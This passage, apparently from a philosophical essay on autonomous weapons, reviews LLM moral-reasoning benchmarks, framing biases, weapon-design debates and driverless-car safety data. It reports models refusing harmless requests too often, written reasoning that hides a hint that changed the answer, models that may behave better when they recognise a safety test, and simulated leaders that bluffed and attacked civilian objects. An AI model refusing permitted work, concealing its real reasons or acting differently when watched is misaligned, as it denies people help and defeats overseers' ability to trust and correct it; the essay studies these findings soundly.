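### Scoring the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) examines how a model reaches its answer. For this test, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, with at least 20 for each dilemma. A criterion might be that the response mentions a particular person who could be harmed, or that it explains how two duties conflict. Each criterion has a weight from 3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental), and a second AI model determines which ones the response meets. Two responses with opposite conclusions can therefore both score well. When experts wrote good arguments for both sides of 30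 dilemmas, the two sets scored about equally well.

The 14 models in the main test mostly avoided illegal or harmful recommendations, meeting between 72.0% and 85.5% of the criteria for this. They were much worse at weighing considerations against each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 26.9% of the criteria for weighing, and the best model, a version of Qwen3, met 65.1%. This is the same kind of difficulty that the two officers who disagreed about the bridge faced. A model's results in mathematics or coding didn't predict how well it would do on the test.

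Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think these scores understate the models' ability. The philosophers had to list everything a good analysis should consider, but the models only had to discuss the case, so a model could leave out a point it would have included if asked for a full list. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write lists of criteria too, and measured how much of the philosophers' lists the models' lists covered in 100 cases.

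| Model | Share of the philosophers' criteria covered by its list | Score for its ordinary discussion of the case |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

They also found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's instructions by being too specific. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points. Lazar concludes that reasoning well about a single written case is "either solved or solvable" for current models.

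The last row of the table is a reason to doubt this. Llama 3.2 3B did badly in WARBENCH, yet its list covered nearly as much as those of the leading models. If such a weak model can list most of what matters, then doing so takes knowledge of what people usually mention but little judgment. Zhu and Lazar accept that listing considerations is a different task from organising them into a sound answer. The second ability matters more to the captain, because a weapon that could list twenty considerations about the deserter would still have to decide whether to fire.

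### Wording that should not matter

Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that several models are biased toward answering no when asked whether someone should do something, even if the question is reworded so that "no" favors the opposite choice. 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may answer no when asked whether to leave the call and help, and no again when asked whether to stay on the call. Similarly, a model with this bias might answer no when the captain asks whether the sergeant should shoot the deserter, and no again when she asks whether he should hold his fire.

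*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies. In the first, 285 people and four models, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, answered 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems about cooperation. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and also tended to answer no. Both biases appeared again in a second study, with 474 new participants and reworded dilemmas, and in a third using everyday conflicts from Reddit. In an earlier version of the research, GPT-4o was an exception to the bias towards no. The fourth study compared versions of Llama 3.1 and found both biases in the one its developers had trained to be a chatbot, but not in the version without that training.

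People can also die when a weapon does nothing, for example if it doesn't fire on a gun that is shelling a town, so a bias toward inaction is less reassuring than it may sound. And if the weapon holds its fire because of how someone phrased the order, it hasn't spared anyone for a good reason.

*The yes-no bias of large language models reflects answer order and wording* (2026) argues that the bias isn't a shift in moral judgment. It summarises the effect in a formula for the probability that a model chooses an option:

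P = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here θ is how far the model leans towards the option, m is how far the framing of the question pushes it, and s determines how decisively it chooses. The function σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a model leans slightly towards holding fire, with θ = 0.5, while m = 1 and s = 1. If the framing favours holding fire, the model chooses it 82% of the time, and if the framing is against it, only 38% of the time. A researcher who used only one framing would misjudge the model's lean, but one who used both could work it out. This is a good defence of the claim that the model has a stable lean, but the captain's weapon will act on one framing at a time, so the framing could still change whether it fires.

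Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments don't hold up.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant stories and pictures to moral questions. For example, a description of a foul smell or a pleasant picnic might come before a question about whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. In cases with a clearly right answer, unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing it by more than 30% on average. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered it, so part of the effect probably came from adding any story at all. GPT-4.1's answers changed much less, with no significant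 shift on two of the three sets of questions.

Lazar reports a more encouraging result from his lab. Its researchers generated over 4,000 cases, kept the best 1,000, and asked models to identify the morally relevant facts in each. Adding irrelevant details, a chat transcript, or distractors like those Shaw and colleagues used made little difference, except to a very small model. This is compatible with Shaw and colleagues' result, since a model can identify the right facts and still give a different verdict after reading about a bad smell. Model size seems to matter in both studies, as it did in WARBENCH.

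### Facts that should matter

Stability alone is easy to achieve. A landmine responds the same way however anyone describes the person who steps on it, so a test also has to change something important and check whether the verdict changes. In an example from UAB Reporter, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party, while it makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

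*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) sets up such a test by rewriting dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. One version spells out the benefits of breaking it, another vividly describes the suffering this would relieve, and a third changes the relationships between the people involved. The answers are hard to score. If a model becomes more willing to break a rule after reading about "terrified screams", the wording may have manipulated it, or it may be responding to how bad the suffering is. Whoever scores the test has to decide which facts are relevant, and philosophers disagree about that.

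Lazar's lab avoids some of this difficulty by changing only the amount of something. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, steadily increasing the feature that counted in its favour. For example, the versions might describe saving 1, 5, 20 and eventually 1,000 civilians. A coherent model should prefer an option to some fixed alternative more often as the number of civilians it saves rises. When asked directly, models ranked the versions correctly about 97% of the time. But when they compared each version with unrelated alternatives, even the best models scored only between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a model without the usual later training. The choices were between rather arbitrary statements, so the results don't predict what a model would do in a war, but they suggest that a model can correctly rank one outcome above another without giving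 the difference consistent weight in its choices.

In another experiment, the lab asked models for help getting around rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate, or that should have had an exception. The researchers tried to choose cases in which helping would harm nobody, and added others in which refusing was clearly right. OpenAI's models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case, while Grok helped with many requests it should have refused. Claude and Gemini distinguished the cases better, though they also refused too often. Lazar blames the way developers train models rather than a limit on what models can do. An army would want to know whether a model can tell a lawful order from an order to shoot the men rescuing the wounded, which a model that treats all rules alike can't do.

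### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A model may give a stable and sensible verdict for reasons other than those in its explanation. The software that picked out fighters by their boots could come with a language model whose explanation for each choice was that the man had a rifle. That explanation would be plausible and might even justify the killing, but the software would have selected the man because of his boots.

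Current "reasoning" models write out their thinking before they answer, but this written reasoning is not a complete record of what produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint at the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may disclose more of what influenced their answers.

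*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) classified the moral explanations of 13 models on a scale of moral development. Nearly all of them used the language of the highest stages, which appeal to general principles, regardless of the model's size or how it was prompted. In some models, the justification did not match the chosen action. The study calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that training teaches models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning, though its evidence for this is only correlational.

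MoReBench compares the scores of models' written thinking with the scores of their final answers. After correcting for length, the two were moderately correlated (0.47), but with only 14 models this could be chance, and the correlation was weaker without the correction. Even a perfect correlation across models wouldn't show that the thinking produced any particular answer.

A better test is to change the fact given as the model's reason. If its stated reason for sparing a man is that he was wounded, we can describe the same man without the wound. If the model now recommends shooting him, the wound probably made the difference. If it still recommends sparing him, the wound may have been irrelevant to its answer, or there may have been a second sufficient reason, such as his raised hands. Testing the wound and the raised hands separately and together would help to tell which. Establishing what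 a model responds to would take many such comparisons, including cases that couldn't have been in its training data. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* proposes pairs of dilemmas in which the answer that sounds most principled is the wrong one. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) would instead measure competence by structural conditions on a model's judgments, without comparing them with people's.

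Passing tests like these would be good evidence that certain considerations guide a model's answers. Functionalists might count this as acting for reasons, at least if the considerations also played the right role in the model's actions.

### Simulated wars

Some researchers have models make military decisions instead of discussing them. The models in Drinkall's conflict simulations attacked civilian objects, though models of that kind can explain why this is wrong. Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had three newer models play rival leaders in a nuclear crisis. They sometimes signalled intentions they didn't act on, and none ever chose to give way, even when it was losing. Bluffing may be good strategy, but it also means a commander can't predict a model's actions from its stated intentions.

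Lazar separates understanding reasons from being disposed to act on them. Most tests measure understanding, while these simulations come closer to measuring the disposition to act, though still not very close. A model may treat a simulation as a game in which nobody dies, as people do when they bomb cities in a computer game, and so behave worse in the test than it would in a war. The opposite error is more dangerous, because a model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than it would in the field.

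The simulations also test a different kind of decision. A leader who threatens a nuclear strike has to predict how a rival will respond, while the munition over the wood has to determine whether one man is still fighting. A model that escalates recklessly in a nuclear crisis might be very good at recognising surrender, so an army would have to test the model on the specific decision it planned to delegate.

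### From answers to weapons

None of these experiments can show that a model cares about the wounded men it mentions. Sparks points out that moral judgments resemble both beliefs and desires. We try to get them right, as we do with beliefs, but they also move us to act. A written test mostly examines the part that resembles belief. Tests of what a model does when sparing someone makes its task harder would reveal more about its dispositions, but a model could be disposed to spare the wounded without caring whether they lived. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) holds that current models lack moral competence if that requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. People who think moral judgment requires consciousness will agree, and they should do so however well a model scores on MoReBench.

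The difference between judging a written case and operating a weapon matters even to someone who doesn't care about consciousness. Nearly all these tests give the model a short description written by a person. Lazar argues that anyone who has reduced a real situation to fewer than 500 words has already done almost all the work of noticing what matters. The truck at the gun position was difficult because that work still had to be done.

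Lazar's lab has begun to test models on first-person video, where most of what appears is irrelevant. It labelled 190 clips with the morally relevant facts and the reasons these might support. The lab has no human scores for comparison, and he doesn't claim to know yet how good models are at this. A munition would have a harder task than these models, because the people below would have reason to deceive it.

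Suppose a model nevertheless passed every written test, and the captain installed it in her munition. One program would detect people, another would describe them to the model, and a third would turn the model's answer into an order to fire. If the second program described the deserter as "man carrying mortar tube" and left out that he was crying and walking away from the front, the model could reason flawlessly and still have him killed.

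## Whether human soldiers meet the standard

Armies have to choose between machines and the soldiers they actually have, so it isn't fair to compare the machines only with soldiers at their best. The sergeant in the wood noticed that the deserter was crying and wondered why, and the captain's munition compared badly with him. A real sergeant who had lost two friends to mortar fire that morning might have seen the tears, enjoyed them, and shot the man.

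### Ordinary troops and ideal ones

Young makes this objection to Purves, Jenkins and Strawser in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, and concludes that only ideal troops would have reasons that made them preferable to the weapons. Skerker and colleagues admit that the right-reasons objection "cuts both ways", but they concede less. They would welcome the machines on this ground only if most soldiers killed from evil motives, while for Young it is enough that regular troops sometimes do. How much this matters depends on what the right reasons add to a killing. If McMahan is right that a subordinate's intentions carry little weight, it may not matter much to a commander.

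Real motives are also harder to sort than this comparison suggests. Suppose a private hates the enemy and also wants to protect the town from the gun. To find out which motive controls him, we can ask whether he would still shoot if the man on the hillside dropped the shells and raised his hands. If he wouldn't, his hatred is ugly but doesn't determine whom he kills, and it is far from obvious that his shot is worse than the weapon's.

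Other soldiers fire because someone told them to. Killing the man with the shells is justified because he is helping to shell a town, not because of the order. But a firefighter who breaks down a door because her captain told her to may still be acting indirectly for the right reason. She trusts him to have a good reason, and she would stop if she saw a child leaning against the door. A soldier who would shoot anyone on command is different, because he would obey whether or not there was a good reason. So we can't tell whether obedient soldiers meet the standard without knowing what they would do if given a bad order.

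*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) also defends the weapons partly because they would spare young soldiers the risk of doing wrong and being to blame for it. Skerker and colleagues, by contrast, think it matters that a person can suffer over a decision to take a life. A soldier may need a quiet moment afterwards, or feel regret even though she did nothing wrong. They admit that an experienced soldier may come to kill without much emotion. If a killing is justified, it seems strange to want someone to suffer over it, and an army that could spare her that suffering has some reason to do so. Skerker and colleagues need only the understanding that makes such suffering possible.

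### What we know about why soldiers fire

Arkin's case for robots relies partly on a 2006 mental health survey of American troops in Iraq, which Howard also mentions in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*. Researchers asked soldiers and Marines about their treatment of civilians, torture, and reporting comrades. A sizeable minority approved of torture in some circumstances, and many would not commit to reporting a comrade who had harmed a civilian.

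These answers are alarming, and some respondents may have hidden worse views. But they came from one country's troops during a counter-insurgency, and a soldier who approves of torture in a survey may never commit it. More importantly, the survey covers attitudes and misconduct, while Young needs to know why soldiers fire when firing is lawful. A soldier who would cover for a friend's misconduct might still fire only to protect others.

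Heller (2023) reports that about 90% of American soldiers in Vietnam shot at the enemy. He takes the figure second-hand from a book chapter on military robots, and it is hard to see how anyone could have counted reliably during a firefight. Heller attributes the high rate to training and the instinct for self-preservation. If he is right, many soldiers fire from habit or fear, without hating the enemy or thinking about whether their cause is just.

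Armies drill soldiers to fire without stopping to think, which is awkward for the right-reasons view. A defender can reply that a reflex may still respond to the right things. If a soldier's training makes her lower her rifle just as quickly when a man raises his hands, her reflexes respond to some of the considerations that matter, and she can explain them afterwards. But then a weapon engineered to respond in the same way would seem to do much of what she does at the moment of firing, so the difference would have to be in what she could do if she did stop to think.

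The best-known statistics about soldiers' errors concern misidentification, not motives. Heller cites an estimate by Gregory McNeal that 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq resulted from misidentification, and one by Larry Lewis that misidentification caused 50% of civilian casualties in Afghanistan. The estimates cover different wars, so they needn't conflict. Neither estimate measures how often soldiers misidentify people. If soldiers killed ten civilians and misidentified seven of them, those seven mistakes might have come from twenty decisions or from twenty thousand.

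A soldier who mistakes a farmer's drainpipe for a mortar and shoots him may still have excellent reasons, because she made an empirical error while trying to protect her comrades. Figures like these are therefore useful to someone who holds the outcome view and wants to know who kills fewer civilians, but not to Young, who compares soldiers and weapons by their reasons.

The same is true of much of the research on judgment under stress. In his later reply to critics, Heller lists noise, heat, fatigue, anger and above all fear as the conditions most responsible for bad decisions in combat. Schwarz and Renic had complained that he treats soldiers as irredeemably flawed, and he answers that they offer no evidence that training can remove these biases. He may be right, but an army that can't teach soldiers to recognise a mortar through smoke while terrified could still do fairly well at teaching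 them not to shoot prisoners, which is a different task.

### A standard that people often fail

Critics of autonomous weapons can accept all this evidence and say that a standard still applies to people who fall short of it. Football referees, for example, are still expected to be fair even though they sometimes favour the home side.

That is true, but the example also helps the other side. We accept a sensor's ruling on whether the ball crossed the goal line, although the sensor has no sense of fairness. So even if people ought to do a job for certain reasons, it could still be acceptable for a machine to do it without them. The right-reasons requirement might likewise apply only to people who kill, and not to machines. Purves and colleagues need it to apply to all killing, but then killings by hateful soldiers break it too, so an army can't meet the requirement just by sending people.

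Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, offer a better reply. They admit that people constantly fall short of the standards we want in war, but object that autonomous weapons "will lack the very capacity to meet these standards". Skerker and colleagues also hold that the capacity to act for moral reasons matters, whether or not a soldier exercises it.

Soldiers sometimes use their capacity for moral judgment. If they never did, it would be hard to say what the capacity was worth. An army can encourage them to use it by teaching recruits why prisoners matter, shaming those who boast about beating them, and putting murderers on trial. A soldier who shot a prisoner ten years ago may understand what he did and warn others against it.

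Engineers can correct machines too, and in one way more easily. If a weapon kills someone it should have spared, they may be able to update every copy within a week, while an army has to teach the same lesson again to each year's recruits. Engineers can't make the weapon feel remorse, and this may matter a great deal to the victim's family, since an apology from an engineer who wasn't there is a poor substitute for one from the person who fired. But it isn't clear that remorse prevents further wrongful killings better than a software update does.

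### Refusing an unlawful order

A soldier can also refuse an immoral order. Purves and colleagues argued in 2015 that a weapon unable to make moral judgments can't do this, so it would be much easier to get machines to commit crimes.

Heller answers that engineers could program the basic rules of the law of war into a weapon so that no operator could override them. Such a weapon would never attack anyone it had classified as a civilian, whatever its commander ordered. In Arkin's design, the laws of war are in the robot's long-term memory, and changing them takes special permission from two key-holders. Heller thinks weapons like this would be an improvement, because soldiers seem far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to disobey them. He cites a project that, as of 2023, listed 20 conflict locations with more than 1,000 deliberate killings of civilians a year.

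These numbers are terrible, but they don't show how often soldiers obey. They include killings that nobody ordered, and they leave out the people who are alive because someone refused. When American troops massacred hundreds of villagers at My Lai in 1968, most of those who took part did what they thought their officers wanted. But a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, landed between soldiers and a group of villagers, told his crew to open fire on the Americans if they attacked, and got the villagers out.

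Arkin's two keys would protect civilians from a vengeful captain, but probably not from the captain's government. A minister who wants a massacre can appoint both key-holders, or order weapons without the lock. He may not need to do either, because the weapon spares only those it classifies as civilians. If he had his engineers define every male over fifteen in a rebellious district as a fighter, the weapon would kill schoolboys without breaking its rule. A soldier given the same definition can see a boy with a satchel and realise that the definition is a lie. The soldier may still shoot, but the minister can't be certain that he will.

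This uncertainty protects people even when most soldiers obey. According to UNSW's *Controlling killer robots*, the philosopher Jessica Whyte asked what would have happened if protesters in Sudan had faced killer robots instead of regular soldiers. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that some will refuse and that others will join them. With enough machines, he would need to worry only about the few people who maintain them. This seems to me the best reason for wanting people to do the killing. It doesn't depend on whether soldiers usually act for the right reasons, or on the machine's lack of a mind, since it would apply equally to an army of fanatics.

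### Sparing a lawful target

Soldiers may also decline to kill people they have a legal right to kill. George Orwell describes such a case from the Spanish Civil War. A man jumped out of the enemy trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but he wrote that a man holding up his trousers "is visibly a fellow-creature", and he didn't fire. He added that he was a poor shot and would probably have missed.

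In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) base a legal and moral argument on cases like this. They grant that autonomous weapons may one day obey the law better than soldiers do. But the law of war permits soldiers to attack enemy fighters and never obliges them to. Shany and Shereshevsky think this freedom to hold back is fundamental to keeping war humane, and that autonomous weapons would remove it by attacking every lawful target they found. They therefore want a person to be able to intervene while an attack is under way, which is more than Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require. MacIntosh reports a similar argument by O'Connell, who calls the moment before a weapon takes effect the last chance to reconsider.

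Opponents of autonomous weapons often appeal to compassion, and defenders reply that soldiers also feel rage. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this exchange by valuing the choice itself. A soldier might spare someone out of pity, on principle or on a whim, and they think each of these possibilities keeps the outcome open. The target can then hope that his death isn't already decided, and they connect that hope with human dignity.

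I doubt that choice can matter so much apart from the reasons for it. Suppose engineers made a munition spare one lawful target in twenty at random. Its victims could hope to be lucky, and nobody would know the outcome in advance, but hardly anyone would think this restored their dignity. Shany and Shereshevsky would reply, surely rightly, that a random number isn't a choice, but a whim that no reason could influence isn't much better. We admire Orwell for seeing something about the man and responding to it. If so, the argument from choice is really an argument for someone who can respond to reasons, and it faces the same objections as other arguments of that kind.

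The victim's hope also depends on how his enemies fight. Heller points out that compassion is irrelevant to someone dropping bombs from 25,000 feet or firing a rocket at a target 50 miles away. A man about to be hit by such a rocket has nobody to appeal to either. Shany and Shereshevsky's argument is therefore strongest where a soldier, or a drone pilot with a good picture, can see what the target is doing.

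An autonomous weapon also need not attack everyone it lawfully can. The captain set her munition to attack only people carrying or firing mortars, so it would not have attacked Orwell's man unless he had a mortar. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that their argument would be weaker if machines learned to hold back as people do, though they see few signs that states plan to build such machines. They also allow that other considerations could override it, especially if the weapons greatly reduced suffering, which makes it a pro tanto objection like the one in the 2015 paper.

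### Whether mercy makes war worse

Heller doubts that sparing enemy soldiers is even a good thing. At Anzio in the Second World War, British soldiers saw a German who was enjoying the spring weather and hadn't noticed he was exposed. They argued about whether to kill him and decided to frighten him away instead. Their sergeant said they should have shot him, because he would now tell his friends exactly where their trenches were.

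Heller agrees with the sergeant, because the soldiers couldn't know what the German would do later, and he might have gone on to execute prisoners or murder Jews. Heller adds that if such mercy were common enough, the side that showed it would lose, which would be a disaster if that side was defending itself.

The sergeant had a good point about the trenches. But the argument about what the German might do later is weaker than it looks, even for someone who cares only about consequences. Unless a war kills more people than fight in it, the average soldier kills no more than one person, and a soldier the enemy spares halfway through the war has less time left to kill anyone. Killing him certainly ends one life and saves, on average, less than one. Heller could say that killing enemy soldiers also helps to win the war, or that the life of someone fighting for an unjust cause should count for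 less. Both replies are reasonable, but they depend on which side is winning and what it is fighting for, so they don't show that mercy usually makes war worse.

His claim about losing the war also assumes more mercy than anyone has proposed. If nine soldiers in ten fire when they should, an army can survive the occasional soldier who, like Orwell, chooses not to shoot. The rarity of mercy is a reason not to treat it as a major protection for anyone, but it isn't evidence that the few who show it have poor judgment. Some of them may have seen correctly that a killing would achieve nothing.

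### Killing without anger

Young and Heller both take some comfort from the fact that machines can't hate. Renic and Schwarz reply that many of the worst killings in history required very little hatred from the people who carried them out. They argue that systems that sort people into categories and process them efficiently tend to weaken the restraints on killing, though they don't claim that autonomous weapons are morally equivalent to genocide.

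Renic and Schwarz begin with colonial wars. In the Second Boer War, the British cleared the countryside in systematic drives, like a sporting shoot, and measured success by a weekly "bag" of killed, captured and wounded. In the Nazi camps, guards identified prisoners by coloured triangles sewn on their clothes. In Vietnam, American commanders judged progress by counting enemy bodies, which rewarded troops for killing anyone who might pass for an enemy. Renic and Schwarz see a milder form of the same problem in the American drone programme, where targeting standards slipped as strikes became routine. They quote Barack Obama's worry that the programme gave "the illusion that it is not war".

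Renic and Schwarz use the psychologist Herbert Kelman's account of three processes to explain how ordinary people come to take part in violence. When an authority approves the violence, people feel the decision is no longer theirs. When the work becomes routine, they concentrate on doing it properly and have fewer occasions to ask whether they should do it at all. And when they stop seeing the victims as human, their usual inhibitions no longer apply. Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons encourage all three. An operator who has seconds to check a machine's choice will tend to defer to it. Programmers and officers each do a small part of the work of choosing targets, and the target appears as a pattern in data.

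This is a serious objection to the idea that a lack of bad motives makes killing safe. A clerk who felt nothing about the people on his list could do more harm than a soldier in a rage, because the soldier eventually gets tired. But people did the killing in all of these cases. They were capable of moral judgment, and the system taught them not to use it. Any evidence these cases provide against machines is therefore also evidence against relying on soldiers' moral judgment.

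Still, the body count in Vietnam worked by giving soldiers an incentive. Wayne Smith, an American medic, said that it corrupted their values, which implies that they had values to begin with. By contrast, a commander who wanted machines to kill more people would only have to change a setting. But a machine wouldn't report a dead farmer as an enemy to win a promotion, although it might learn to do much the same thing if its engineers had trained it by rewarding it for kills.

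### What follows for the requirement

Soldiers' widespread failure to meet the standard isn't a reason to lower it and ask only that they obey the law, although armies already do roughly that for the purposes of a court. The vengeful sergeant still killed the deserter for the wrong reasons. If acting for the right reasons matters morally, both his killing and the munition's were wrong, and his may have been worse because he could have done better.

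The requirement can remain an ideal, but the evidence makes it much less useful as an argument against machines. Purves and colleagues can't assume that the soldiers a commander sends will kill for the right reasons, and nobody knows how often they do. Soldiers might refuse an order, though, and the value of that depends on what the commander asks of them. If she orders them to treat everyone in a village as an enemy, their refusal could save hundreds of lives. If she sends a soldier up the hill to stop a man carrying shells to a gun that is bombarding a town, the soldier could also refuse, but it is hard to see why anyone should want that.

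## Whether the same objections apply to driverless cars and medical machines

A driverless taxi understands right and wrong no better than an autonomous weapon does, and it too can kill people. If a machine that can't judge morally shouldn't decide who lives and who dies, that objection seems to apply to the taxi as well, and to some of the machines that treat the sick and wounded. Yet few people who want to ban autonomous weapons also want to ban these machines. Either their objections also count against machines they don't want to ban, or something about weapons makes the objections apply only to weapons.

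### The charge of a double standard

Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that almost all the usual objections to autonomous weapons also apply to driverless cars. Hackers can attack a car too. A car must understand a police officer directing traffic and cope with drivers who break the rules, which he thinks is no easier than telling a uniformed fighter from a civilian. And if a car kills someone, it may be just as hard to say who is responsible. Philosophers who write about cars try to solve that problem, while those who write about weapons treat it as a reason for a ban. Dombrovszki thinks we should either welcome both technologies or reject both, unless somebody finds a morally relevant difference, so he isn't arguing in favour of the weapons.

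Some of his comparisons are weaker than others. He admits that camouflage and deception are common in war, but thinks this hardly matters, because everyone has an interest in a clear distinction between combatants and civilians. But a guerrilla who dresses as a farmer to get past a checkpoint has no such interest. A driver who signals left, by contrast, nearly always wants other people to know he is about to turn. A machine's success on the road is therefore poor evidence of how well it would recognise fighters in a city.

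Responsibility also works differently in practice. A court can make a car company compensate a dead pedestrian's family without settling who deserves blame. The family of the farmer with the drainpipe would have to seek compensation from a foreign army, perhaps while the war continued. But this difference comes from how courts and armies work, and an army could set up a compensation fund.

Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Autonomy*, separates the practical difficulty of managing a new technology's risks from the morality of giving machines certain functions. Most of Dombrovszki's examples concern risk, and he is right that we should judge risk by the same standards on the road and in war. But someone could agree with him and still think that no machine should be given the function of killing enemies. The right-reasons objection concerns the morality of giving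 machines that function, and it is meant to avoid condemning driverless cars.

### The authors' reply

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser offer several reasons for treating cars differently from weapons. Cars are meant to take people places and will rarely have to make lethal choices, whereas weapons will make them continually. The benefit of driverless cars comes from avoiding empirical and practical mistakes, such as failing to notice a cyclist or braking too late, so people don't rely on them for good moral judgment. Passengers also still decide where to go, and in 2015 they could take back control of Google's car. Purves and his colleagues thought people gave up more autonomy by boarding a bus.

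The authors don't insist that these replies work. In a passage Dombrovszki quotes, they say they wouldn't be very worried if their argument also ruled out driverless cars, because any machine that makes life-and-death decisions should have to meet a high standard. They add, "It is plausible that no autonomous system could meet this bar."

The point about passengers is the least helpful. A passenger in the back of a driverless taxi can't grab the wheel in time to prevent a crash, and choosing the destination gives her no say over whom the car hits on the way. A pedestrian hit by the car didn't choose to ride in it. If the pedestrian has no complaint, it must be for another reason, perhaps that driverless cars make the streets safer for pedestrians too.

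### The safety record

The paper could cite only 700,000 miles driven by Google's cars without an accident, a distance over which a human driver would have had about 2.5. There is now far more evidence. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It claims they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death.

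Waymo compares its taxis with people driving passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same types of road, excluding freeways. It takes the human crash rates from police records and adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the injury rates for unreported crashes. Waymo chose the method and has a commercial interest in the result, but it publishes data that lets other researchers check it.

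The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, also found that the taxis crash less. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared federally required crash reports with state records of human drivers' crashes. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives the results for about 50 million driverless miles in four cities. Waymo's cars were in 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81% fewer with injuries. The overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

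Insurers have less reason than Waymo to overstate the cars' safety, but the mileage figures came from Waymo, and the researchers had to judge which minor bumps an ordinary driver would have reported. The human average also includes people who "can be impaired or drowsy", as the institute's president says in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), so the study doesn't show that the cars are safer than a sober and attentive driver. Another limit is that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026).

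Even with these limits, the figures support the authors' account of where the benefit comes from. According to Waymo, human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while its own cars had 15. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, from 169 to 88. We would expect this if the cars are good at noticing red lights and oncoming traffic but can do little about an inattentive driver behind them. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes the one death in the federal reports on Waymo's cars between June 2025 and May 2026. A motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo and fell into the road, where another car ran him over. Nothing in that account suggests the taxi had to choose between lives.

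But this benefit doesn't distinguish cars from weapons, which may also make fewer such mistakes than people do. If that is enough to excuse a car's lack of moral judgment, it should excuse a weapon's too.

### How often a car has to choose

Philosophers have imagined many cases in which a driverless car must swerve into one pedestrian to avoid five, but a car that detects all six early enough to choose among them can usually brake. *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* calls arguments from such cases too contrived to be of practical use, and Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that they get in the way of serious discussion.

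Still, a choice of whom to hit may be rare for one car but not for all of them. Suppose a country's cars drive three trillion miles a year, roughly as far as Americans drive, and face such a choice once in every billion miles. They would make 3,000 of these choices a year, possibly more than all the autonomous weapons in a small war would make. Dombrovszki narrows the gap further by counting only a weapon's accidental killings of civilians, since combatants are legitimate targets. But the authors' objection also applies to killing legitimate targets, including the man with the shells.

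Rarity matters more when we weigh the objection against the benefits. Suppose the same cars save 20,000 lives a year, and that each of the 3,000 choices is as bad as a tenth of a death because a machine without moral reasons made it. The objection then weighs as much as 300 deaths, so the cars are still worth having. Almost none of their benefit comes from choosing whom to hit. But a weapon usually achieves its purpose by choosing people and killing them, so the objection grows with every successful attack.

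This is a good answer to the charge of a double standard. The authors can apply the same pro tanto objection to autonomous weapons and driverless cars, and find that the benefits of cars outweigh it far more easily. But by that standard, saving enough civilians would outweigh the objection to a weapon too. Someone who accepts driverless cars because they save lives, but would ban the weapons however many lives they saved, needs to identify some other difference between them.

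Driverless cars rarely face dramatic moral choices, but they often face ordinary ones. A car that leaves a cyclist more room may move closer to oncoming traffic, and one that drives slowly past a school delays everyone behind it. Dombrovszki asks whether a car should ever exceed the speed limit by 10%. Engineers must decide these matters in advance or train the car on examples. Either way, the car distributes risk among people all day without understanding why their lives matter. Each choice changes anyone's risk only slightly, which may be why it troubles so few people.

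### Four machines

Medical machines help to show which differences matter, because some of them make decisions about life and death every time anyone uses them.

| | Is killing the purpose? | Has the person at risk consented or benefited? | How often does a moral choice arise? | Can a human step in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in an unavoidable crash | No | The passenger has consented. The pedestrian hasn't, but may be safer overall | Rarely in this form | Not in time |
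| System that ranks casualties | No | Usually no consent, but each may have had a better chance beforehand | Whenever there is too little help for everyone | Yes, if a medic has time to check |
| Automatic defibrillator | No | An unconscious patient can't consent, but the shock is for his benefit | Hardly ever | Yes, before the shock |
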